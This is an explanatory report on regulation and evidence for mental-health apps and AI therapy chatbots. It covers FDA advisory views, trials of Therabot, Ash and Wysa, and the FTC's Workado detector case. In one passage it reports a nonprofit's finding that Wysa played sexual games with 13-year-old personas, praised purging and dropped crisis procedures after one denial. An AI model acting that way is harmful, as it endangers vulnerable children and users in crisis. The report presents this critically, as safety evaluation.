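An earlier clearance shows how modest the evidence can be. Rejoyn is a prescription app for adults aged 22 and over who have major depression and already take an antidepressant. It combines exercises in recognizing and remembering emotional faces with short lessons based on cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), and its maker tested it against a sham app. In an analysis of 354 participants summarized by Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, depression scores fell by 9.03 points with Rejoyn and 7.25 with the sham. The scale runs to 60. The difference was therefore

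9.03 − 7.25 = 1.78 points,

and about 80 percent of the improvement among Rejoyn's users also occurred among people using the sham. With a p-value of 0.0568, the result narrowly missed the usual 5 percent threshold.

POM's erectile dysfunction trial came about as close to significance as Rejoyn's, but Rejoyn also did significantly better than the sham on two established secondary measures, one that patients filled in and one that clinicians scored. No one in the trial had a serious adverse event related to the treatment. The FDA weighs probable benefit against risk, and a small benefit can justify clearing a very safe product that people use in addition to their medication. That small benefit would be a poor reason to stop taking the medication, but an advertisement that said only "FDA-cleared for depression" could leave readers thinking they can use the app instead.

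### What the advisers wanted from an AI therapist

On November 6, 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee how it should evaluate generative AI for mental health. The committee advises the agency and cannot bind it. Staff presented an imaginary patient with major depression who is often tearful and has repeatedly refused therapy, but who is willing to try software. A clinician prescribes an app built on a large language model, which holds conversations like a human therapist's and which the patient uses alone at home. The FDA then changed the scenario step by step:

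- The maker sells the app without a prescription to people who already have a diagnosis of depression.
- The app itself diagnoses and treats depression in people who have never seen a clinician about it.
- The app diagnoses and treats several conditions related to sadness, in people who may have no disorder at all.
- The users are children or adolescents.

Members saw benefits in the prescription version, including earlier treatment and better access in rural areas. They wanted a clinician to examine the patient before prescribing it, partly because substance use or a metabolic illness can cause psychiatric symptoms. They also wanted the clinician and patient to agree on a plan in case the patient got worse, and suggested a one-tap button in the app that would connect the patient to emergency help.

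The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that members felt waiting lists "may not be ideal controls" in trials, and the fuller minutes record support for stronger comparisons. The committee wanted researchers to exclude as few people as possible, so that participants resemble real patients. It also wanted them to measure daily functioning as well as the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression survey, because an app might lower someone's score without getting them back to work or to seeing friends. The committee also asked how often the app misses a sign of danger. If 200 people improve and the app overlooks one suicidal message, the average score will still look fine.

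The members considered every non-prescription version much riskier. They would consider direct sale to people with diagnosed depression only if the symptoms were mild and the evidence was as strong as for supervised use. For an app that makes the diagnosis itself, they wanted close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, extensive data from randomized trials and a way to stop treatment when the app is uncertain. They thought current AI could not reliably rule out other illnesses or detect suicidal intent. They set the strictest requirements for the app covering several conditions. For children, they called for large trials involving pediatric specialists and strongly opposed unsupervised use.

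The committee also suggested that trials should show that an autonomous app performs as well as one with human involvement. Finding no significant difference between the two would not be enough, since a small trial can easily miss a real difference. Researchers usually decide beforehand how much worse the new treatment could be and still count as comparable, and then show that any shortfall is smaller than that margin. The margin has to be well below the benefit that the supervised version has already shown. If the supervised app beats a sham by 1.8 points, as Rejoyn did, a margin of 2 points would let an app that is no better than the sham qualify as comparable.

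The advisers wanted the label to tell users that they are talking to an AI and not a human therapist. It would also state the app's purpose and limits, who can prescribe it, how its maker showed that it works, and what to do in a crisis. But Tom Maddox, a committee member, argued that reminders cannot overcome people's tendency to trust automated systems, and that regulators may need to limit what the software is allowed to do. Zuckerman pointed out that patients who avoid therapy are unlikely to heed warnings. Both points seem right, which makes a label a poor substitute for a safe design, though buyers and clinicians can still use it to see what the maker is promising.

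Members wanted the maker to monitor the app after it goes on sale for declining performance, overuse and harm, and to prevent it from gradually being used for purposes it was never tested for. They also wanted the prescriber to see how the patient was using it. Usage figures will be hard to interpret without symptom scores, because someone who opens the app five times a day may be following the treatment faithfully or may have become dependent on it.

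### Less proof before sale, more monitoring after

The FDA next published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on August 18, 2026. It covers generative AI in medical devices of all kinds. The paper is not draft guidance, and the agency states on its web page for the paper that it does not set out even proposed expectations for evidence. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) counts 26 questions for the public, with answers due by October 19.

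The FDA proposes to judge risk by how much the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong answer. An app that explains what depression is would rank low on both scales, while one that decides without a clinician whether a severely depressed person needs urgent care would rank near the top of both. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, the FDA does not say how much evidence each level of risk would require or how the levels correspond to its existing device classes. It also does not say which generative AI products are devices, which is the most important question for a wellness chatbot.

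Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026) describes three sources of evidence. The maker would first run large numbers of automated tests, perhaps with simulated patients. It would then confirm the results with real users or clinicians, in a randomized trial if the risk and the claims call for one. Finally, it would monitor the product on the market. Conversational software is harder to test than software that reads X-rays, because a maker can't just run old transcripts through a new model. The new model's first answer may differ from the old one's, and a real patient would then have replied differently.

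The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Monitoring is better than a trial of a few hundred people at catching rare harms and at detecting when an update has made a chatbot worse. It is much weaker at showing that the product works, because it usually has no control group and may lose track of people who quit. The exchange therefore seems reasonable for a product that already has one sound trial, but for a product with none, it would replace the most useful evidence with a larger amount of weaker evidence.

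### Patients before authorization

The FDA is already trying a version of this trade. Its pilot program, Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO), lets selected makers supply devices to patients in a Medicare program for chronic disease before the devices are authorized. The makers must collect and report data on how patients do. The FDA announced that it planned to accept up to about ten makers in each of four clinical areas, one of which covers depression and anxiety. When it announced the first participant, the agency said it had not yet evaluated whether the selected devices are effective for the uses in the pilot (*Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, 2026).

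By late August the FDA had selected four companies for its pilot, two of them in mental health. Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot* describes SonderMind's product as a smartphone app for adults with moderate depression or anxiety, for use alongside therapy or medication. Limbic's product, Unpacked, is closer to the committee's hypothetical therapist. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that Unpacked uses a voice AI to deliver 20-minute CBT sessions by telephone to Medicare patients with depression or anxiety. Licensed clinicians supervise every patient, receive safety alerts as they arise and can take over. Limbic excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders, and frail people over 80.

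Limbic's best evidence is a study published in Nature Medicine in March 2026. It randomly assigned 227 volunteers with concerns such as low mood or worry to one session with a human CBT therapist, a standard language model, or the same kind of model inside Limbic's software, which checks messages to and from the model. Twenty-two clinicians rated the transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted each session. On a scale used to assess human therapists, Limbic's version averaged 4.5 and the standard models averaged 3.2. About three-quarters of the AI-led sessions scored higher than 90% of the human-led sessions.

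This strongly supports a capability claim, that the software can conduct a session experts judge to be good CBT, but it does not support an outcome claim. As Innolitics points out, the ratings measure the quality of the therapy in a transcript, not whether patients get better, and each volunteer had only one session. The volunteers had also said they were not at risk of harming themselves.

The paper gives some figures on safety checks as well. Limbic's detector for suicidal thoughts and possible abuse had an F1 score of 0.69. F1 combines the share of dangerous messages that the detector catches (recall) with the share of its alarms that are correct (precision):

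F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

A detector scores 0.69 if it catches 90 percent of dangerous messages and 56 percent of its alarms are correct, or if it catches only 56 percent and 90 percent of its alarms are correct. The false alarms in the first case would irritate the supervising clinicians, while the missed messages in the second could lead to deaths, so a buyer should ask for both percentages. Unpacked has other safeguards, including its clinicians, and the detector's score alone does not show how often a patient in danger would go unnoticed.

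The FDA has said that it has not evaluated effectiveness, so Innolitics goes too far in reading Limbic's selection as a sign that the agency found enough clinical evidence to put Unpacked on the market. Patients could easily make the same mistake if a company advertised that "the FDA selected our AI therapist". Many readers would take this as official approval, and under the FTC's net impression test the company would need to support that implied claim too.

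The agency would learn more from the pilot if it included a comparison group. A program with limited places could allocate them by lottery and track the symptoms of the people who had to wait. This waiting-list control would have the weaknesses the committee pointed out, but it would be far more informative than the scores of Unpacked's users alone. The agency will also learn little from the pilot about the patients Limbic excludes, some of whom are among the most likely to need urgent help.

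### Germany pays first and checks within two years

Germany has run a similar national system since 2020. Its federal drug and device agency, BfArM, keeps a directory of health apps that doctors and psychotherapists can prescribe and that public health insurers must pay for. A maker can apply only if its app is a certified medical device, and must then show that the app has a "positive care effect". This can be a medical benefit, such as fewer symptoms or a better quality of life, or an improvement in how care works for patients, such as easier access or better adherence to treatment.

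This definition is broader than the FDA's idea of effectiveness. An app could qualify by helping patients stick to their treatment, without proof that their depression eased. That benefit may be worth paying for, but evidence of it would not support an advertisement saying that the app reduces depression.

A maker that has a comparative study can apply for a permanent listing. One that doesn't can apply for a provisional listing of up to a year, which the agency can extend by up to another year. To do so, the maker has to submit early data and a plan for a proper study, and insurers pay for the app in the meantime. If the study fails, the agency removes the app. By autumn 2023 more than fifty apps had entered the directory, most of them provisionally, and about half a dozen had come off it, some because their makers had not shown a benefit.

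Before the removals, insurers paid for apps that turned out to have no proven effect, and patients spent months on them that they could have spent on something better. But the system did identify these apps and remove them, which rarely happens to a wellness app. Germany's arrangement is defensible because it has a deadline. TEMPO participants also have to gather data, but in Germany the maker must produce a comparison by a fixed date or its app is removed.

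### Britain separates selling from buying

In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published guidance on digital mental-health products in February 2025. Under the guidance, software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose and its functions are substantial enough. A digital leaflet about depression would probably fail the second condition because it only displays text, while a chatbot that tailors treatment to each user's answers would probably meet it.

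Mental-health apps that count as medical devices face less scrutiny before sale in Britain than in the United States. Under the current British rules, much of this software falls into the lowest risk class, where the maker declares that its product meets the requirements and no outside body examines the evidence first. Such an app can carry a mark showing that its maker has accepted legal duties even if no official has read a trial of it.

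Apps face closer scrutiny when the health service decides what to buy. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service, publishes evidence standards that are much higher for an app that treats a condition than for one that provides information. NICE can also recommend a product while evidence is still being collected, as it did in 2023 for nine digital therapies for adults with depression or anxiety. These standards are for buyers, so a company that sells directly to the public doesn't have to meet them.

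Britain's advertising code partly fills this gap. A company may claim that its product treats a disease of body or mind only if it has evidence for the claim and the product is a licensed medicine or a properly marked medical device. The maker of an unmarked wellness app therefore cannot advertise the app as a treatment for anxiety, even if an excellent trial supports the claim. In the United States, the trial could satisfy the FTC, but the claim would also be evidence to the FDA that the maker was selling an unauthorized device.

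### Do strict rules only produce vaguer claims?

All these systems give makers a reason to avoid naming a disease. Critics say that strict requirements don't produce better evidence because companies replace "treats depression" with "supports your emotional journey" and sell the same product to the same depressed people. This account fits the numbers in the United States, where tens of thousands of apps are on the market and fewer than twenty devices have been authorized. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told the November meeting about a gray area in which companies market products one way and people use them as mental-health tools.

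FDA authorization hasn't brought companies much commercial reward either. Pear Therapeutics, which in 2017 became the first company to get a digital treatment authorized, went bankrupt in 2023 after finding no reliable way to get paid for apps priced at over $1,000. Akili Interactive gave up on prescriptions after poor sales and sold its assets in 2024, according to Healthcare Brew's *New year, new digital therapeutics pilot* (2026). A founder could sensibly conclude from these two cases that a wellness label is the better business decision.

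The objection is right about how companies behave, but that is not a reason for the FDA to ask for less proof. If makers could say "treats depression" without a trial, patients could no longer learn anything from the phrase, and companies like Click that had paid for trials would lose the one thing that distinguishes them. Pear and Akili already had their authorizations when they ran into trouble, which suggests that the problem was payment more than the standard of proof. Germany's approach is more promising because it offers makers guaranteed payment for producing evidence. Bradley Karlin of ARPA-H, a federal health research agency, told the November meeting that US insurers were also starting to favor FDA-cleared prescription apps and were not yet covering standalone chatbots.

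Vague wording also protects a company less than the objection assumes. Even if an app falls outside the FDA's rules, the FTC requires its maker to have evidence for whatever its advertisements imply. The FDA can also consider an app's design and how the company finds its customers, as well as the wording. But both agencies have limited staff and decide case by case whether to act, so a carefully worded app can stay on sale for years before either of them acts. The most useful addition to the FDA's eventual guidance on generative AI would be worked examples showing which chatbots it considers devices, including some that never mention a disease.

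## Do mental-health apps have the evidence their advertising implies?

The FTC's clearest challenge to an app's promises about the mind is still its 2016 case against Lumos Labs, which makes the Lumosity brain-training games. Lumos advertised that playing for 10 to 15 minutes several times a week would delay memory decline, protect against dementia and improve performance at work, at school and in sport. It also advertised to people with serious conditions, including stroke patients, people with ADHD and veterans with brain injuries. The FTC alleged that Lumos lacked sound science for these claims and falsely told customers that studies proved them.

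Lumos lacked evidence connecting its games to daily life. Anyone who plays a memory game every day gets better at the game, but may still forget as many appointments as before. The company also featured testimonials without disclosing that it had solicited many of them through contests, with prizes such as an iPad or a trip to San Francisco.

Under the settlement, Lumos accepted a $50 million judgment, which the FTC would suspend after the company paid $2 million. The settlement also requires Lumos and two of its officers to have human clinical testing before they make a broad range of claims about cognition. That requirement was probably the stronger deterrent, since a company can treat $2 million as an advertising expense.

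The FTC does not seem to have brought a later case over whether a mental-health app works. The closest is an inquiry into HeHealth, which claimed its AI app could detect disease from intimate photographs. FTC staff demanded the company's evidence and sent it the formal notice about unsupported claims, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *AI-powered detection app gets FTC scrutiny*. The agency sued the telehealth company Hims & Hers in July 2026, but that suit concerns patients' data and billing, according to Hughes (2026) in *FTC sues Hims & Hers over alleged privacy violations, deceptive billing practices*. Illinois and Nevada banned therapy chatbots in 2025 because the software had no license like a human therapist's, as The Star's *Are AI therapy chatbots safe to use?* (2025) reports. Such a ban applies whether or not a chatbot helps people.

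### Claims in the app stores

With so few cases, most of what outsiders know about these claims comes from researchers who read the advertising themselves. For *Using science to sell apps* (2019), Larsen, Huckvale and colleagues searched the US Apple and Google stores in November 2017 for apps about depression, anxiety, schizophrenia, self-harm and substance use, and kept 73 of the highest-ranked. Two people coded each store description, and a third settled their disagreements. A description counted as claiming effectiveness if it linked the app to detecting a condition, improving symptoms or mood, or helping people manage their own condition.

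By that standard, 47 of the apps (64 percent) claimed to work. Only two apps described any evidence about the app itself. One mentioned a pilot study, and the other said users regularly reported feeling better afterwards. Only one app cited a scientific paper, which validated a questionnaire.

Scientific language was much more common than evidence. Twenty-four descriptions named a specific technique, so the researchers looked for trials or systematic reviews of each technique for the relevant condition. Just over half of the pairings of technique and condition had good support, most often cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) for depression or anxiety. But eight of the 24 apps named at least one technique with no such evidence. Several promoted "binaural beats", which involve playing a slightly different tone into each ear.

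None of this proves that the other makers broke the law. They had to hold evidence, but they did not have to print it in a store description, and the researchers did not ask to see it. Still, a customer comparing apps in 2017 could rarely tell which makers had tested their products. The researchers had also planned to separate claims about low mood from claims about clinical depression, but gave up because the descriptions did not clearly distinguish them. The FDA uses the same distinction to separate wellness products from medical devices.

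*Artificial Intelligence–Based Mobile Phone Apps for Child Mental Health*, a 2025 review, rated 25 of 27 apps as "clinical-proven". That rate is so far above the 2019 audit's that the two teams probably counted different things. Only four of the 27 apps were specifically for children, so a parent would still need to know whom the makers had tested them on.

Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps*, a 2026 assessment by a nonprofit that advises families, tested how five products behave. Working with Stanford psychiatrists, its researchers set up accounts for fictional users aged 8 to 15 and held more than 3,100 exchanges. They gave their worst rating to Wysa, a chatbot with 6 million users that accepts 13-year-olds. They report that it played sexual games with 13-year-old personas, praised purging, and ended its suicide-crisis procedure after a single denial. Two products that schools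 provide, Alongside and Sonar, did far better because people intervened. When the researchers simulated a crisis, a staff member phoned the child's guardian within 15 minutes. The other two apps, Earkick and Youper, disappeared from app stores during the testing.

This was mainly a safety test with invented teenagers, and it could not measure whether Wysa relieves anyone's symptoms. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* reports on a small British trial that tried to measure this in 76 patients waiting for therapy from the National Health Service, about two-thirds of whom got Wysa. Over 12 weeks, depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. The researchers lost touch with 30 of the patients, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. But it does not support the name "Wysa: Anxiety, Therapy Chatbot", under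 which Google's store has listed the app, according to *Exploring the Ethical Concerns in User Reviews of Mental Health Apps* (2026).

### The Therabot trial

Therabot had a larger trial with a much better result. Researchers at Dartmouth College built this chatbot by further training a large language model on therapy dialogues that experts had selected. In 2025 they published the first randomized trial of a therapy chatbot that uses generative AI.

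*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau) reports on 210 adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's social networks. All had clinically significant symptoms of major depression or generalized anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder, and many had more than one of these. The researchers randomly gave 106 access to the chatbot, Therabot, and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could then use it unprompted for another four. On average they sent 260 messages and spent about six hours with it.

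The depression measure was the PHQ-9, which runs from 0 to 27. According to The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent review of the trial, the Therabot group's scores fell by 6.13 points in four weeks and the waiting list's by 2.63. By eight weeks the falls were 7.93 and 4.22 points, which put Therabot ahead by

7.93 − 4.22 = 3.71 points.

For the other two conditions, the review gives effect sizes as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. Researchers can use it to compare results from different questionnaires, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Therabot's advantage in anxiety was 0.84 at four weeks and 0.79 at eight. For worries about weight, it was 0.82 at four weeks and 0.63 at eight. All four differences were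 statistically significant.

The publicity made the results sound even better. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) announced a 51 percent average reduction in depression symptoms, a figure that covers only Therabot's users. If their 7.93-point fall was 51 percent, they started at about 15.5 points. For people on the waiting list, a 4.22-point fall from the same starting point would be about 27 percent, so access to Therabot accounts for roughly 24 of the 51 percentage points.

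Nicholas Jacobson, the senior author, also called the results comparable to those of "gold-standard cognitive therapy". But nobody in the trial was assigned to a therapist, so Jacobson was comparing Therabot's volunteers with patients in other studies, who may have been more seriously ill or less keen on the treatment. The Dartmouth center's research brief says that future trials should compare Therabot with an active control and with in-person therapy of similar length.

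Trained staff also reviewed every reply after Therabot sent it. They intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and another 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. That is about one intervention for every four users. Michael Heinz, the first author, said in the same announcement that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

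### Better than waiting, or better than something else?

By the eighth week, volunteers on the waiting list had improved more than half as much as those using Therabot. Their improvement is a rough estimate of how much the users would have improved without it.

Some of the remaining difference may come from the daily prompts, companionship or hope rather than from the therapy. People on a waiting list may also put off looking for other help because they expect to get the app soon, which would make the app look better by comparison. A comparison with waiting is still the relevant one for someone who faces a year's wait for a therapist and has no other options, but it is much less useful to someone choosing between a paid therapy app and a free general-purpose chatbot.

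*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatMind, an AI therapy app, with ordinary ChatGPT and with no treatment in 147 adults who were not in psychiatric care. After three weeks, depression scores on the PHQ-9 had fallen more with either chatbot than with no treatment, with effect sizes of 0.47 for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT. The difference between the two chatbots was close to zero. On anxiety, wellbeing and a second depression scale, neither did significantly better than no treatment.

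The trial cannot show that the two chatbots are equally good. Its planners chose a sample size to detect a very large effect, of 1.24, so the trial could have missed a modest advantage for either product. Only 39 percent of the ChatMind group completed all nine sessions, against 62 percent of the ChatGPT group. But the trial also doesn't support a company's claim that its therapy app is better than a general chatbot.

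*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to an AI chatbot, face-to-face group therapy with human therapists, or a waiting list for 12 weeks. On a 21-point anxiety scale, the chatbot's users improved by 2.17 points more than the students in group therapy. A company could easily advertise this result as "beats human therapy".

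The same users improved by 2.15 points more than the waiting list, so group therapy did no more for students' anxiety than waiting did. Outperforming a treatment that had no effect is weak evidence of how the chatbot would compare with an effective one. On depression, the chatbot beat the waiting list by 1.99 points. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, apparently a second report on the same trial, says that group therapy also reduced depression by the end of treatment. It lists anxiety, wellbeing and life satisfaction, but not depression, as the outcomes on which the chatbot did better than group therapy.

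Pooled results follow a similar pattern. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined trials in university students and found that chatbots reduced depression by 0.41 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.44 compared with waiting lists or low-intensity alternatives. Two other trials compared a problem-solving chatbot called MYLO with a version of ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns people's statements back into questions. MYLO had no reliable advantage. Average results slightly favored ELIZA, but the margins of error were so wide that either program could be clearly better.

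*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten trials with 1,301 participants. It found an effect of 0.40 on depression and practically none on anxiety, and rated the certainty of both findings as low. The prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a similar new trial would probably fall, runs from a large benefit to a small harm. Eight of the ten chatbots chose their replies from prepared material, so the average is weak evidence about generative products such as Therabot.

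They found that chatbots had a smaller effect on depression in trials with waiting lists (0.19) than in trials that gave the control group something to read (0.53). The usual worry is that waiting lists exaggerate benefits, which would tend to produce the opposite pattern. However, one trial in Malawi supplied well over half of the participants in the waiting-list comparisons, and it found almost no effect. The trials also differed in their chatbots, countries and patients, so the effect of the comparison is hard to isolate. A trial that divides people among several comparison groups, as the Czech and Israeli trials did, avoids this problem.

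### Woebot's modest name

Woebot was one of the first therapy chatbots, and its makers had randomized evidence early. In the first trial, college students used it for two weeks while a control group read an information e-book. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reports an effect size of about 0.44 in Woebot's favor for depression and no significant difference in anxiety. The figures Yuan and colleagues extracted cover just 56 students.

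In the app stores, the product was called "Woebot: The Mental Health Ally". The word "ally" implies no particular result, so the name was a weaker claim than the trial could support. Based on the trial, the company could fairly have said that Woebot reduced students' depression symptoms more than an e-book did over two weeks, but not that it relieves anxiety. The trial also provided little evidence about later versions, because the students had used Woebot inside an instant messenger.

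Woebot Health shut down its chatbot in mid-2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements, according to *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025).

### Ash's larger claims

Slingshot AI launched its chatbot Ash in July 2025, about three weeks after Woebot closed, and advertised it in bolder terms. Healthcare Brew's *As AI therapy grows, clinicians try to chart a path forward* (2025) quotes the slogans "AI built for therapy" and "AI-powered mental health support". The terms and conditions said that Ash was not a provider of mental health services and offered users a chance to "self-help". Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association, speaking about such apps in general, objected that companies market them as treatment and then deny it in the fine print. Derrick Hull, a psychologist at Slingshot, replied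 that signposts throughout the app make Ash's limits clear. Those signposts may help users, but people see them only after the slogans have persuaded them to sign up.

At the launch, Hull also described Ash's support as "grounded in clinical evidence" (HLTH, 2025). Hull may have meant research on psychotherapy in general, since the company had trained Ash on records of real therapy. Hull could hardly have meant finished research on Ash, because the company's main study began collecting data on May 15, 2025, and Ash launched on July 22, two days before anyone in the study could have reached its ten-week assessment. When Russell Fulmer, a counseling professor, pointed to the lack of peer-reviewed research, co-founder Daniel Reid Cahn replied that such research was coming but would take time, and that early results were encouraging.

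*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which came out that November, followed 299 adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety. The current version, which tracks them for up to a year, reports that after ten weeks depression had fallen by 0.93 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.79. But the study had no control group, and Hull, Zhang and colleagues, several of them company employees, acknowledge that natural recovery or a placebo effect could explain the improvement. They argue that it is larger than the improvement in other studies' control groups, where symptoms typically improve by 16 percent.

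The Therabot trial offers a less flattering comparison. Ash's users also came through advertisements on Meta, and they began with an average PHQ-9 score of 15.45, almost the same as the estimate for Therabot's users. Their starting scores had a standard deviation of 4.95. If the authors used that figure to calculate the effect size, the improvement was about

0.93 × 4.95 ≈ 4.6 points in ten weeks.

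People on Therabot's waiting list improved by 4.22 points in eight weeks without any chatbot. This shows that people much like Ash's users can improve by nearly as much while they wait. Ash may still have an effect, since the two groups of volunteers may differ in other ways.

The study's inclusion criteria could also have inflated the results. Users had to complete at least one follow-up assessment to be included, so anyone who tried Ash once and left in frustration was not counted. The researchers grouped the remaining users by how their depression, anxiety, activity and social support changed over ten weeks, and the largest group, 57.2 percent, were "non-responders".

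Slingshot AI chose other figures for its publicity. In slides prepared for the FDA, it reported that 72 percent of users "saw a decrease in their loneliness" and 75 percent felt more connected socially. These figures are compatible with the 57.2 percent because they measure different things. But the company didn't specify in the slides how large a decrease had to be to count. If any decrease counted, one point on the study's four-question loneliness scale would have been enough, and many people's answers vary by that much from one month to the next. The slides also include a statement from the company's website that Ash "isn't designed to treat, track or diagnose disorders".

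That disclaimer creates a second mismatch. Slingshot told Healthcare Brew that Ash was mainly for people without clinical-level disorders, but its study admitted only people whose scores suggested they had one. The study therefore measured improvement in depression among people the company says Ash isn't mainly for. ClearHealthCosts (2026) reports that Slingshot also presented the study as evidence that Ash won't lead seriously ill users astray. The study's safety results were good. Clinicians agreed with all 76 of the software's crisis alerts and found no missed crises in a sample of 1,200 sessions. But the study excluded the users this assurance is about, those with psychosis, severe addiction or active suicidal thoughts.

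Reviewers were unimpressed by the study. The health newsletter STAT headlined its article *Slingshot AI's chatbot study lands with a thud* (Aguilar, 2025). Even a paid consultant to the company wrote, in The Hemingway Report's *Reflections on Slingshot's Real World Study*, that a study of this design cannot show whether Ash caused the improvement.

Two later studies leave that question open. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and Sarma, 2026) tracked users' daily functioning over four weeks and describes its data as preliminary. *Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (2026) compared active users with people who had registered but weren't using the app. The active users reported better mental health, less use of urgent medical care and better functioning at work. But people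 who are coping well may find it easier to keep using an app, and the paper states that its results cannot establish cause.

Slingshot could test whether Ash reduces symptoms by using the design Dartmouth used. It already recruits volunteers online and sends them questionnaires, so it would mainly need to make a randomly chosen half wait ten weeks for access. Until it runs that trial, it can accurately say that people who kept using Ash reported fewer symptoms after ten weeks. But most readers would take that to mean that Ash caused the improvement, and the company has no trial to support that.

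### What an advertisement for Therabot could say

If Therabot went on sale in the form the researchers tested, the trial would support a claim like this: "In a randomized trial, adults with symptoms of depression who used Therabot for four weeks, with trained staff reviewing its replies, improved more than adults on a waiting list." An honest advertiser might add that the average difference was 3.5 points on a 27-point scale. The trial would support similar claims about anxiety and weight concerns.

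The trial would not support the claim "Therabot cuts depression in half", because people on the waiting list improved about half as much as those who used the app. Nor would it support "As effective as a therapist", because no group in the trial was assigned one. It would not support "Help whenever you need it, with no human involved" either, because staff read every conversation and the trial did not test the app without them. Companies may find this last claim the most tempting, since paying those staff is expensive.

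## What proof must a company hold before it says its AI is accurate or safe?

An accuracy claim ought to be easier to support than a promise to relieve depression. A company selling software that detects AI-written text can run it on texts whose authors it knows and count the right answers, without a control group or weeks of follow-up. The FTC alleged that Workado, which sold such a detector, had no good evidence for the accuracy it advertised.

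### Workado's 98 percent

Workado claimed that its AI Content Detector could tell human writing from AI writing with over 98 percent accuracy across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. According to the FTC's April 2025 announcement of the case, Workado also said it had developed the detector with blog posts, Wikipedia entries and other varied material to make it more accurate for the average user.

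The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) summarizes a complaint alleging that Workado lacked competent and reliable evidence for the 98 percent accuracy figure when it published it. The detector's model had training suited only to academic writing, but Workado's customers were submitting marketing copy. In tests on non-academic text written by AI, the model was right only about 53 percent of the time. An accuracy figure that is correct for student essays can be badly wrong for product descriptions.

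Chris Mufarrige, who heads the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said the detector "did no better than a coin toss". Whether that is fair depends on how often it also flagged human writing. If it flagged 53 of every 100 AI texts and 53 of every 100 human ones, a flag would be no evidence that a text was written by AI. If it flagged only 2 of every 100 human texts, a flag would be useful evidence, although the customer would still miss nearly half of the AI writing. The coin comparison may be too harsh, because the FTC's notice describes the 53 percent as a result for AI-generated text, while its press release describes it as a result for general-purpose content. Under either description, the result was far below 98 percent.

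Workado settled, so no judge ruled on these allegations. The FTC's commissioners voted 3-0 to make the order final. The order covers any product marketed as able to detect AI-made text, images or video, and lasts 20 years with some exceptions. Workado may not make claims about how well such a product works unless it has competent and reliable evidence "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness". The settlement requires no payment, but each later violation could cost the company up to $53,088.

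The standard resembles the one for health claims, except that the FTC left out the word "scientific", and with it the expectation of a randomized trial. The omission makes sense because Workado never promised that using the detector would change anything for the user. If a company said its software detected depression with 98 percent accuracy, that would be a health claim, and the stricter standard would apply.

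The FTC also added "timeliness". The health standard already requires enough evidence of sufficient quality, but the age of the evidence matters more for a detector than for most products, because companies keep releasing new chatbots that may write differently from the old ones. A careful test on a 2023 chatbot's output could be useless three years later, even if the detector had not changed.

The settlement also requires Workado to post a description of its evidence on the product's web pages within one day of making a claim. Most companies have no such duty. The description lets customers see what kind of writing Workado tested the detector on, such as essays. But Workado writes the description itself and does not have to publish the test data.

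### What a test of 100 texts can show

The FTC did not specify how many texts are enough. Suppose a company tests a detector on 100 texts and it gets 98 right. The true accuracy, meaning the share it would get right over a very large number of similar texts, could be somewhat higher or lower. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95 percent confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 percent of repeated tests. For a proportion close to 100 percent, a good choice is the Wilson interval:

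(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n).

Here p is the observed accuracy (0.98), n is the number of texts (100), and z is 1.96, the usual value for 95 percent confidence. The interval runs from about 93 to 99.4 percent. The simpler textbook method, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, gives 95.3 to 100.7 percent, but accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent.

This test would not justify advertising "over 98 percent", because a detector with an accuracy of 94 percent could easily have produced the same score. The company would need a better result on a bigger sample. If the detector got 990 of 1,000 texts right, the confidence interval for its accuracy would start at 98.2 percent.

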